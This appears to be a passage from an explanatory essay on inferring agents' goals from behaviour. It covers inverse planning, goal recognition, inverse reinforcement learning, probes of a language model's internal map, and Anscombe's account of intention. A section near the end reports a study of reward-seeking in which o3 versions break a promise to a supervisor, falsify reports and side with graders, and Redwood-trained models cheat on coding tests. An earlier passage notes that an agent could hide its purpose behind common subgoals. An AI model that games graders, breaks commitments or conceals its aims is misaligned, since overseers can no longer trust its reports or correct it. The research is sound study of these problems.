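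Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults films of a large and a small agent in a maze with a flower and a tree. The adults judged whether the large agent wanted the flower or the tree, or wanted to help or hinder the small one. The inverse planning model's predictions had an overall correlation of 0.83 with their judgments. A rival model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and how fast it was changing, had a correlation of 0.77.

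The rival cue model was better than inverse planning at recognising when the large agent wanted the flower or the tree. It was much worse at recognising helping (0.67, compared with 0.86 for inverse planning) and hindering (0.66, compared with 0.81), even though the researchers had fitted it to people's own answers. In many films where people were sure that the agent was helping, the cue model gave helping and hindering about equal probability. When the researchers fitted it to films without a boulder and tested it on films with one, its correlation fell to 0.42.

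Inverse planning also failed on one film, in which the small agent is about to enter the room with the flower when the large agent comes up behind, pushes it once and goes off to the tree. People saw the push as help, but in the model it wasn't evidence of help, because the small agent was nearly there anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help with things that will probably fail, which the model can't easily explain. Both cases suggest that people count a gesture of help as help even if it makes little difference to the result.

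Later models have replaced grid squares with more realistic physics. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined a planner with a program that simulates forces and collisions. They tested it on films in the style of Heider and Simmel, in which two agents push or drag objects. Its inferences about goals had a correlation of 0.82 with people's judgments. The correlation was below 0.6 for every alternative model, including a version of inverse planning without physics.

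Simulating the physics helps distinguish a tug-of-war from cooperation. Two agents pulling one object in opposite directions stay close and move together, which looks like cooperation to a system that has learned only from patterns of movement. One such system did not identify the relationship in any of the films where agents competed over an object. The simulation can detect that the jerky motion doesn't fit a shared destination. Even so, it identified the agents' exact goals in these films only 59% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

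Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, modeled an agent with two hands and a pile of blocks. Their model favors plans that take less energy, using a rule of the same form as softmax, and it simulates gravity. A builder may pull out one block so that the ones above it drop into place, a move that would seem pointless in a model without gravity. Sixty people judged which structure a builder was aiming for, or which first move had led to a given structure. The model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.88, and the fit was significantly worse when gravity was left out.

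### Comparing the cheapest plans

Baker and colleagues' method needs the value of every action in every state for every goal, and a complete record of what the agent did. Neither is realistic for someone watching a computer network or a kitchen, where the number of possible states is enormous and many actions go unseen. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) showed how to avoid both requirements by running an ordinary planner twice for each candidate goal.

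This is a form of goal recognition, the task of ranking a given set of goals from a partial record of actions. For each goal, the first run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the right order, with any number of other actions in between. The second finds the cheapest plan that does not. Call the first cost minus the second Δ (delta). Ramírez and Geffner give each of the two plans a weight of exp(−β × cost), as in the softmax rule, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. The probability of the observations under that goal is then

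P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

The probability is below a half when the observed actions are a detour on the way to the goal (Δ is positive) and above a half when avoiding them would have been the detour (Δ is negative).

Their main example is a "noisy walk" on an 11 by 11 grid. An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row and heads for one of six goals, A to F. A horizontal or vertical move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs √2. The agent is going to E, but it wanders, and its path isn't part of a shortest route to any of the six goals. An earlier method of theirs, which kept only goals with an optimal plan that matched the observations, would have rejected all six.

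After six steps, the shortest route to A that includes the observed path has length 7 + 3√2, or about 11.24, and the shortest that doesn't has length 1 + 5√2, or about 8.07. The difference, Δ, is 6 − 2√2, or about 3.17. For C, Δ is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. With β set to 1, the probability of the observations is about 0.04 if the goal is A and 0.30 if it is C. If the goals began with equal probabilities, C is about seven and a half times as likely as A. The most likely goals are A, B and C for the first three steps, and C and D after the seventh. By the eleventh, the most likely goal is E alone, which is the true goal.

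Ramírez and Geffner compare the observed path with the shortest plan that avoids it, which can separate goals that a comparison with the shortest plan of any kind would leave tied. Imagine an agent that can't move diagonally and whose first move is upwards. Three goals lie above it: L to the left, M directly overhead and R to the right. Moving up first is an efficient start for all three, so comparing it with the shortest plan of any kind doesn't separate them. But an agent heading for L or R could have started sideways without lengthening its route, while one heading for M would have needed two extra moves. Ramírez and Geffner's comparison therefore gives the upward move a probability of 0.88 under M and 0.5 under L and R, again with β at 1.

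The choice of comparison makes a difference only in this kind of case. An optimal plan must either include the observed actions or avoid them, so the two comparisons agree unless every optimal plan includes them. Masters and Sardina (2019) found in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that the simpler comparison takes less than half the time.

They also proved that if the agent is travelling on a map, an observer can rank its possible destinations from its starting point and present position alone. Someone watching an airport passenger needn't track every trip to buy a coffee or a newspaper, because the distance already walked is the same whichever gate the passenger is heading for, and so doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking still takes account of the route not taken, because it uses the distance from the starting point to each goal. The alien that went round a wall with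 a gap in it has made less progress towards B than it would have by going through, which an observer can see by comparing the distances to B from its starting point and from its present position.

### Where the method can mislead

There are usually many plans for reaching a goal, and the observer should add up the probabilities of all those that fit the observations. Ramírez and Geffner use only the lowest-cost plan that fits and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. They point out that this goes wrong if a goal has several plans with the same lowest cost. Suppose there are four, and only one fits what the observer saw. An agent choosing evenly among them would produce those actions a quarter of the time. The method gives a probability of one half, because it compares the plan that fits with only one of the other three, and the two have equal costs.

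This can distort the ranking of goals as well as the numbers. A second goal with only two equally good plans, one of which fits the observations, also gets a likelihood of one half. The method therefore ranks the two goals equally, although the observations are twice as likely under the second. The approximation is safest when each goal has one clearly best plan. Grids have many equally short routes, so an observer should be wary of small differences between goals in the noisy walk.

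Accuracy and speed also depend on the planner. In one test, an agent stacked six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With a tenth of the actions visible, using a planner that always finds an optimal plan put the true word in first place every time, though on average six words tied for first. This took about 20 minutes per problem. Using a fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds took 53 seconds, but the true word never ranked first. Even with every action visible, this method missed the true word about a quarter of the time. A bad plan for the right goal makes that goal look harder to reach than it is.

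### Counting landmarks

Recognising a goal takes less computation if the program doesn't have to plan while the agent acts. The method of Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi does this with landmarks, which are things that every plan for a goal must include. For example, making coffee requires heating water and adding coffee grounds, while making tea requires heating water and adding tea leaves. The program computes approximate landmarks for each goal in advance. After each action, it scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that the agent has reached. Heating the water gives coffee and tea a score of one half each, and adding the grounds raises coffee's score to one.

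The method is fast and tends to improve steadily as more actions come in, but it loses most of the information in the agent's choice of route. In the maze with a gap in the wall, an agent can reach either A or B by going round the wall or through the gap, so neither route is a landmark for either goal. An observer who only counts landmarks would learn nothing from the alien's decision to go round.

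### Language models as observers

Language models are trained on many descriptions of why people act as they do, so they might infer goals well without a planner. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on standard goal-recognition problems about stacking blocks, activities on a campus, delivering packages and dock-worker robots. The models received a formal description of the possible actions, a list of goals and some or all of the agent's actions, but no worked examples. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the model rated most likely.

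| Actions observed | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.76% | 67.30% | 47.32% | 44.29% | 3.03% |
| 30% | 59.44% | 68.53% | 37.06% | 31.93% | 6.99% |
| 50% | 69.00% | 76.69% | 45.45% | 36.36% | 6.76% |
| 70% | 87.41% | 85.55% | 55.01% | 37.53% | 21.21% |
| 100% | 98.77% | 96.93% | 78.53% | 44.79% | 24.54% |

GPT-4o failed to use added evidence. It was about as accurate with 10% of the actions as with all of them, which suggests that it relied on a general sense of which goals are plausible. Qwen 3.5-9B mostly failed at an earlier stage, often returning an empty or garbled answer. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did use the evidence, but it had to see 70% of the actions before it was more accurate than it had been with 10%.

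GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model than OpenAI's best, nearly matched landmark counting when it saw all the actions. Its lead when it saw only 10% of them is less impressive, because it named 4.9 goals per problem on average, compared with 1.3 for landmark counting. Naming more goals makes it more likely that the right one is included.

There are two reasons not to read this as a ranking of the models' abilities. The prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't help with the scores. GPT-OSS-20B also produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. It probably worked through the actions before answering, while the other two hardly did. Gusmão and colleagues suggest asking for the reasoning first, which would be a fairer test.

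The prompt also didn't mention that actions might be missing from the record. If a block goes onto a stack with no earlier action of picking it up, a model may treat the record as faulty. Qwen sometimes declared the sequence impossible and stopped there, and GPT-OSS-20B once gave every goal the same score for this reason. GPT-5.4 was better at reasoning around such gaps, but it made mistakes even with the full record. In one such problem, it worked out the wrong final stack of ten blocks. Planners routinely track how each action changes the world, and these models seem to have lost much of the evidence at this step.

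The 2026 experiments with physics also included models that can interpret images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the alternative models that correlated below 0.6 with people's judgments of goals in Ying and colleagues' films. In Shah and colleagues' later study with blocks, ChatGPT 5.0 matched people less closely than their planner did.

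## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

Inverse planning and goal recognition start from a list of candidate goals, but inverse reinforcement learning does not. The observer searches all possible reward functions for those that would make the agent's behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave methods for doing this and suggested that it could help machines learn skills from experts or show what a "natural system" is optimising. They also encountered the main difficulty, that a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

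### The rewards that fit

Ann is sitting on a sofa. She can stay there or pick up a cup. Once she has the cup, she can drink, which ends the episode, or put the cup back and sit down again. The three states are therefore on the sofa, holding a cup, and finished. Ann discounts the future by a factor of 0.9, so a reward one step away counts nine tenths as much as it would now. We see her pick up the cup and drink.

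Let p be her reward for picking up a cup and d her reward for drinking, with every other reward zero. Her behaviour is optimal if she could never do better by departing from it for one step. If she put the cup back and started again, she would get 0.9p + 0.81d, so d must be at least 0.9p + 0.81d, which gives d ≥ 4.74p. Setting off must also be worth at least as much as staying put, so p + 0.9d ≥ 0.

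A reward of 10 for drinking and 0 for picking up the cup (p = 0) meets both conditions. The conditions also hold if p is 2, which would mean Ann enjoys picking up cups, or −8, which would mean she hates touching them but does it for the drink. A p of 3 doesn't fit, because she would then do better to keep picking the cup up and putting it back for ever.

Setting both rewards to zero also fits Ann's behaviour. If she has nothing to gain or lose, anything she does is optimal, so watching her for longer can't rule this out.

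Ng and Russell proved a general version of these conditions, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate for rewards attached to states. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, γ (gamma) is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of each next state if the agent follows its policy or takes action a, respectively. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. So the condition only requires that, from every state, the policy leads to a next state at least as valuable on average as the one action a would lead to.

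Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell chose the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward that is zero everywhere, but it is only a rule of thumb. The true margin may be small, as it would be if Ann drinks because she is slightly thirsty.

### Two reward functions for one goal

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In 1999 Ng and colleagues described potential shaping, a way of rewriting a reward function without changing which behaviour is best. Give each state a number Φ (phi), its potential, with zero for any state that ends the episode. Then change the reward for every step to

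new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

To see why this works, add up the rewards along a path that starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁ to s₂. The reward for the second step is discounted by γ, so the total is

old total + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

The two terms with s₁ cancel, and so do the terms for each later state, until the path ends in a state with zero potential or the discount shrinks the last term to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every path from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, so the best path doesn't change.

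In this example, "holding a cup" has a potential of 10 and the other two states have a potential of zero. The table starts from a reward function that gives Ann 10 for drinking and zero for anything else. "Total" means the reward for that step plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards.

| State | Action | Old reward | Old total | New reward | New total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
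| On the sofa | Stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| On the sofa | Pick up cup | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Holding a cup | Drink | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Holding a cup | Put cup back | 0 | 8.1 | −10 | −1.9 |

In both cases, the optimal policy is to pick up the cup and then drink. But someone who read the new reward function without working out its optimal policy would think that Ann collects cups and doesn't care for drinks.

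Turning off the water shows that she doesn't collect cups. Under the new function she earns 9 for picking up a cup, but she loses 10 for putting it back a step later, which is discounted to 9. The two actions together are therefore worth nothing, as they are under the old function. The same behaviour is best under both functions in every kitchen, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Both functions describe the same goal, so an observer doesn't need to tell them apart.

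The earlier alternatives, by contrast, are different goals that happened to produce the same behaviour while the tap was working. With the water off, Ann will keep picking up cups if she gets 2 for picking one up, but will stay on the sofa if she gets −8.

### How much behaviour can reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what an observer with unlimited data could learn about an agent's reward function. This depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If it always acts optimally, its policy shows which actions are best in each state but not by how much, so any reward function with the same best actions fits its behaviour.

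An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its rewards than one that always acts optimally. Under the softmax rule, an agent makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more reward, so the frequency of its mistakes shows how much its actions differ in value. An observer who knows β, the agent's reliability, can then recover the reward function up to potential shaping and one other change, which Skalse and colleagues call redistribution. If the observer doesn't know β, the scale of the rewards is again unknown, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the frequency of mistakes unchanged.

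Redistribution is possible when an action's outcome depends on chance. Suppose a vending machine has one button, which gives coffee half the time and tea the other half. Someone who values coffee at 10 and tea at 0 will press it as often as someone with the opposite tastes, because a press is worth 5 on average to both. Their behaviour differs only once the machine is refilled with just coffee. Redistribution also allows any reward for impossible events, because those rewards cannot affect what the agent does.

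Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward function. Any function that fits an optimal agent is enough to work out the best behaviour in the same environment. Using it in a different environment is much riskier. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between two environments, a reward function that fits perfectly in the first can give that action any average reward in the second. The result requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action, as they naturally would for someone who wants coffee.

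An observer can also ask people which of two courses of action is better. Skalse and colleagues found that noise can help here too. If people misjudge close comparisons more often than easy ones, in the pattern softmax predicts, the observer can infer from their mistakes how strongly they prefer one option. Perfectly consistent answers would reveal only how they rank the options. In practice nobody has unlimited data, and people's mistakes don't follow the formula exactly.

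### Moving the walls

The tap and vending machine examples suggest a remedy: watching the same agent in another setting. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square marked x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is worth a little too, and the agent goes through it when that doesn't lengthen the trip. Both explanations fit the agent's moves in the original maze, but its route when the walls are rearranged shows that y has some value. In a further maze, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, so the observer can begin to estimate how much less y is worth.

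If the experimenter can arrange the environment in any way, a few experiments are enough to find the agent's reward for every state. The agent first chooses between pairs of states. Each experiment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. If it is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best state and a 30% chance of the worst, that state's reward is 70% of the way from the worst to the best. For 100 states and a precision of one hundredth of the range, this takes about 21 experiments.

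The result leaves two minor ambiguities. The experimenter can't learn the reward's zero point or its units, which is like not knowing whether someone counts in dollars or cents. Also, an agent that doesn't care about anything may behave as though it does.

Experimenters can usually change only part of an environment, such as some of the walls in a maze. Amin and Singh simulated agents in 10 by 10 grids with one state worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They tried Ng and Russell's rule of thumb in 100 single mazes with a range of settings, and even the best combination was wrong by more than 5 about at least one state. Choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible was effective for finding the right one. Skalse and colleagues reached a similar view from the theory, citing work by Cao and colleagues (2021) that also found less ambiguity when the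 data came from several tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the ambiguity remains even when a person and a machine act together to help the machine learn the person's reward, if they only ever do so in one environment.

### When the agent's rationality is unknown too

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. People procrastinate, forget things and overestimate themselves in regular ways, not just at random. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn if the agent's rationality is also unknown.

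We can describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, meaning whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's biases. A pair fits if p applied to R produces the observed policy. We would usually say that someone who plays chess well wants to win and is good at choosing moves, but she could also want to lose and always pick the move that serves her worst. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel.

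Other pairs of planner and reward function also fit the behaviour. The planner might ignore rewards and always produce this policy, in which case the reward could be zero. Or the agent might be perfectly rational and get a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does at each moment, with no further purpose. For any reward function, some planner will turn it into the observed policy. Changing the setting, such as by moving the walls, no longer helps to tell these pairs apart, since the chess player who wants to lose will also play well on a larger board, at speed chess and against a child. Whatever a machine did to try to serve this person, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

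When many explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program can calculate the policy from any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs are nearly as simple as the policy, since a program can build each of them from it in a line or two. Reversing everything in the pair we believe adds only two minus signs to its program.

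Worse, the sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to state how biased the person is and in what circumstances. In one anchoring experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would include facts like that, while the absurd pairs have no biases to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this difference in complexity as a conjecture, and acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, so one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is very short.

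### Adding assumptions about people

People often agree about each other's goals, for example that chess grandmasters are trying to win. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake. On their account, these assumptions go beyond a preference for simple explanations and can't be learned from observation alone. One of them is the rationality assumption, which infants already use when they expect an agent to take a direct route across an empty floor.

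An observer can still infer goals from behaviour, but the conclusion depends partly on the observer's assumptions about people. The idea that the chess player wants to lose is easy to dismiss. Someone who says he wants to stop smoking and then lights a cigarette is harder to interpret. Either he prefers to smoke, or he prefers not to and has a weak will, and his behaviour may fit both explanations equally well. How the observer chooses between them then depends on how weak-willed the observer thinks people are. Views on this differ between cultures, and between people asked what the rational choice would be in the same experiment.

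One response is to write known biases into the planner. Evans and colleagues built models in which a person may plan only a few steps ahead or overweight the immediate future, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. This works as far as psychologists have described the biases correctly. Another is to learn the planner from data, for instance by starting with a softmax agent and letting the model adapt to systematic errors, or by training on cases where the goal is known. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt of this kind promising. Starting near softmax is itself an assumption, and it keeps the model away from the reversed pair.

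Some researchers hope to explain human biases as the best use of limited brainpower, perhaps in the environment where humans evolved. The planner would then be rational, once we accounted for the effort that thinking takes. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's "goals", which they are not.

Any such model will be somewhat wrong, and a modest increase in its error can turn a correct conclusion into a wrong one. Say that Ann passes a bakery every evening, and the observer is 90% sure she wants to give up doughnuts. The observer assumes that someone who wants to give up will buy a doughnut on 30% of evenings, and that someone who doesn't will buy one on 70%. Ann does want to give up, but the smell affects her more than the model assumes. If she buys doughnuts on 45 evenings out of 100, an observer using Bayes' rule will still be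 almost certain that she wants to give up. If she buys them on 55, the observer will be 99.8% certain that she doesn't.

The error in the model did no harm in the first case but reversed the conclusion in the second. Watching for more evenings would only have made the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. This usually happens when an observer treats a regular weakness as random noise. The observer counts each lapse as separate evidence about what Ann wants, even though all the lapses have the same cause.

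### Goals that most plans share

Even an observer with the right model of an agent may learn only its immediate goals. Suppose a man takes a second job, saves most of his pay and learns to drive. His immediate goals are clear, but he might be planning to open a shop, leave his wife or move abroad, and each of these plans would start in much the same way.

AI researchers use the term "convergent instrumental goals" for aims, such as saving money, that are useful for so many purposes that agents with very different final goals will pursue them. By Bayes' rule, if every final goal makes saving about equally likely, we learn almost nothing about a person's final goal from seeing them save. Money suits so many goals partly because it can be exchanged for nearly anything. A person who needs timber and a person who needs a lawyer can both begin by earning wages, whereas someone who collects timber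 probably means to build or burn something.

Subgoals still give some evidence about an agent's final goal. Saving is evidence against any goal it would hinder. The form of a subgoal can also matter, so if the man takes driving lessons in a lorry, we learn something about his goal. But the subgoals we see will tend to be the common ones, because most agents have them. The more ambitious a plan is, the longer its general preparations may take, and an observer might see nothing else for years.

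This ambiguity matters most when an agent has a reason to hide its purpose. At each stage, it could act as an agent with an acceptable goal would, and lose little by doing so. How far it could get this way is an open question, but it may be quite far, because most large projects seem to need knowledge, money and tools first.

### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can examine a language model's internals for what it believes and plans, an option they don't have with the man who is saving up. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, the model that picked up useless keys on its way through a grid.

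The model's behaviour looked goal-directed in several ways. When it needed a key to get through a locked door, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. But it made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. A mistake could mean either that it was pursuing a different goal or that it had lost track of where things were.

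To separate these, the researchers trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the contents of each square from the numbers inside the network. The best probe was right about roughly 70% of squares. It found the goal and the agent reliably but spread them over several neighbouring squares, and it was imprecise about where the walls were. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Many of the model's errors may therefore come from an imprecise internal map of the grid, with the goal unchanged.

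Some of the errors counted in that figure would match any map by luck, because in open space two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Overall, the decoded maps predicted an average of 82.5% of the model's moves, slightly fewer than the real grids did. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and goal improved the fit, but extra positions make almost any move easier to explain.

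The model also seemed to plan ahead a little. Before the model began to reason in words, a decoder correctly predicted its next move 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, and its first five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing. After the reasoning, the decoder's accuracy on the next move rose to 66.5%, while the map had become less accurate.

The evidence is weakest on causation. A probe can find information that the model never uses. When the researchers altered the activity at single layers near the points where they had read the map, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The maps are a reasonable guide to the information the model contained, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model used them to choose its moves.

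### How much depends on the observer

There may be no fact about an agent's goal for such methods to find, as Rajcic and Søgaard argue. They think technical repairs can handle cases like the mouse in a maze without cheese. Everitt and colleagues, for example, first measure what an agent can do and then ask how much of that ability it applies to a goal.

Inferring a mouse's goal is harder when there is a second mouse. Suppose both want the same cheese and one moves away from it. That mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, the observer has to model what each mouse thinks the other will do, which soon becomes too much to compute. Many measures avoid this by treating the agent as if it were alone, which assumes that it isn't bluffing.

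Their most general objection is that the mouse may want this piece of cheese or just any cheese. This objection applies to the mouse's internals as well as its behaviour. Looking inside the mouse won't help unless we know which of the two goals we are looking for.

This shows that the observer chooses which distinctions to draw, but not that the observer also chooses the answers. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and somebody could replace the cheese and see. If the mouse runs to the new piece, it wasn't after the original piece in particular, whatever formal model we prefer. Some distinctions never affect what the agent does, as with the two ways of writing down Ann's reward, and in those cases there seems to be nothing left to discover.

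### Making rival goals disagree

An agent's actions help us choose between possible goals only when those goals would lead it to act differently. With the working tap, the original maze and the first piece of cheese, the rival goals would have led to the same action, so even a thousand observations would not have shown which goal the agent had.

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it might instead learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both aims lead to the same answers as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

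Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model was serving the grader or another party, such as users, by changing what it believed about their preferences. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing those preferences. In one set, the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. In a second set, the preferences are swapped. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often they used a given style. A model that serves users should follow the users' preference in both cases, and one that serves the grader should follow the grader's.

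The documents had to give the two parties opposite preferences. In earlier trials they described only one party, and models shifted by about the same amount whichever party that was. The models' written reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, reasoned that because EU law required a certain style, the leadership must want it too.

If the prompt simply states the preferences, a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. One model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this.

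To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tried to tell them apart. They mostly could, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because its training had not fully worked.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it can't finish the work without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

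| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, which would make sense if it had assumed all along that finishing was what counted. The same pattern appeared in a task about falsifying reports. In tests of coding style, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run, though the rise was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Its choices between other parties changed much less.

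Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. One of these, based on gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Another, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned cheating, so these models seem to have learned something broader than a few tricks for passing coding tests.

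This is better evidence of what a model aims at than any number of good scores on ordinary tasks, but it comes from a single o3 training run and mostly short programming problems. Training on the documents might have changed more than the intended beliefs. A model that shows no gap might have failed to recall the documents, and future models might notice that someone has tampered with their beliefs.

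The comparison also covers only the parties the researchers thought to include, so it won't reveal whether a model follows some other standard more closely than it follows the grader or its developers. The test doesn't show why a model sides with the grader, either. The model might be seeking approval, or it might be trying to avoid modification so that it can pursue something else later. Both motives predict the same behaviour while the grader is watching, so separating them would require a situation in which the model believes the grader can no longer affect what happens to it.

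## What separates an intended effect from a foreseen one

An observer who knows an agent's goal still has to work out which of the action's other effects the agent intended. To address this, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) uses the example of a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. As the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* describes the case, someone has contaminated the source with a deadly poison that builds up in the body and whose effects nobody can notice until it is too late for a cure. Suppose the man knows this and wants to kill the people who live in the house.

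In Anscombe's example, a man is moving his arm, pumping water, refilling a tank, poisoning a household and making the pump squeak. All of these descriptions are true, and Anscombe sorts them by asking "Why?" The man could answer that he is moving his arm to pump water, pumping to refill the tank, and refilling it to poison the household. Each answer gives another description of what he is doing, and each action is a means to the next.

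If we ask why he is making the pump squeak, he has no answer of this kind. He may not have noticed, or he may say that he isn't doing it for anything and the pump needs oil. The squeak would belong with the other answers only if he had a use for it, such as covering the sound of an accomplice's footsteps.

The answer also depends on how we describe the act. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oedipus strikes a man intentionally but strikes his father unintentionally with the same blow, because he doesn't know who the man is.

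People can lie about their reasons, including to themselves. Anscombe's check is that someone who does one thing to bring about another can't calmly accept that the second won't happen. If the man learns that a filter in the house removes the poison, he can't keep pumping and still claim that he is doing it to poison anyone. Learning that someone has oiled the pump wouldn't affect that claim, because he foresaw the pump's noise but wasn't pumping to make it.

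Now suppose the man at the pump is a hired hand who knows about the poison but pumps because it is his job. Asked why he is moving his arm, he would say that he is working the pump to fill the tank, and that he is filling the tank to earn his wages. Poisoning anyone is not among his reasons. He is as sure as the poisoner that people will die, but he foresees their deaths as a side effect and doesn't intend them. Most people would still blame him severely, so calling an effect unintended doesn't excuse it.

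### Double effect and the two bombers

Thomas Aquinas usually gets the credit for first giving the distinction moral weight. Augustine had held that killing in self-defence was wrong. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker, and that the defender may intend only the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a later version by Joseph Mangan (1949), in which a person may do something with a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

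- The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Michael Walzer added that the person must try to reduce the harm, even at some sacrifice or risk to himself. This makes the doctrine stricter than it may sound. A doctor can't treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and plead that the death was only a side effect. But the doctrine allows some harms that serve as a means, such as amputating a limb to save the patient's life.

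Philosophers usually test the doctrine on two bomber pilots. The terror bomber bombs a school, killing the children inside, to break the enemy's morale. The strategic bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing the explosion will also destroy the school next door and kill the same number of children. Many people think the second raid could be justified but the first could not. According to McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), moral philosophers agreed until about forty years earlier that a difference in intention explained such judgments.

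The difference is hard to state. In his 1980 lectures, *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett dismissed the idea that the terror bomber kills more "directly", since the strategic bomber also drops live bombs on people. Neither pilot wants the deaths for their own sake, and both would rather accept them than call off the raid. Drawing on Anscombe, Bennett proposed that we intend the effects that motivate us to act. He tried to identify these effects by asking whether each pilot would have been more inclined to cancel the raid if he had expected it to kill no civilians.

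The terror bomber should say that he would call off the raid if he believed it would kill no one, and the strategic bomber should say that he would still go, but their answers depend on what else we ask them to imagine. If we change only the belief about deaths, the terror bomber still believes that his raid will lower morale, so both pilots would go ahead. If we also change whatever else they would conclude from it, the strategic bomber will reason that a raid with no deaths must have missed the factory, so both would stay at home. Bennett saw that we need something in between. The test works if we remove the deaths and anything they would have caused, and leave the rest of the raid unchanged. The terror bomber then loses the drop in morale, while the strategic bomber still destroys his factory.

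### What an intention does in a plan

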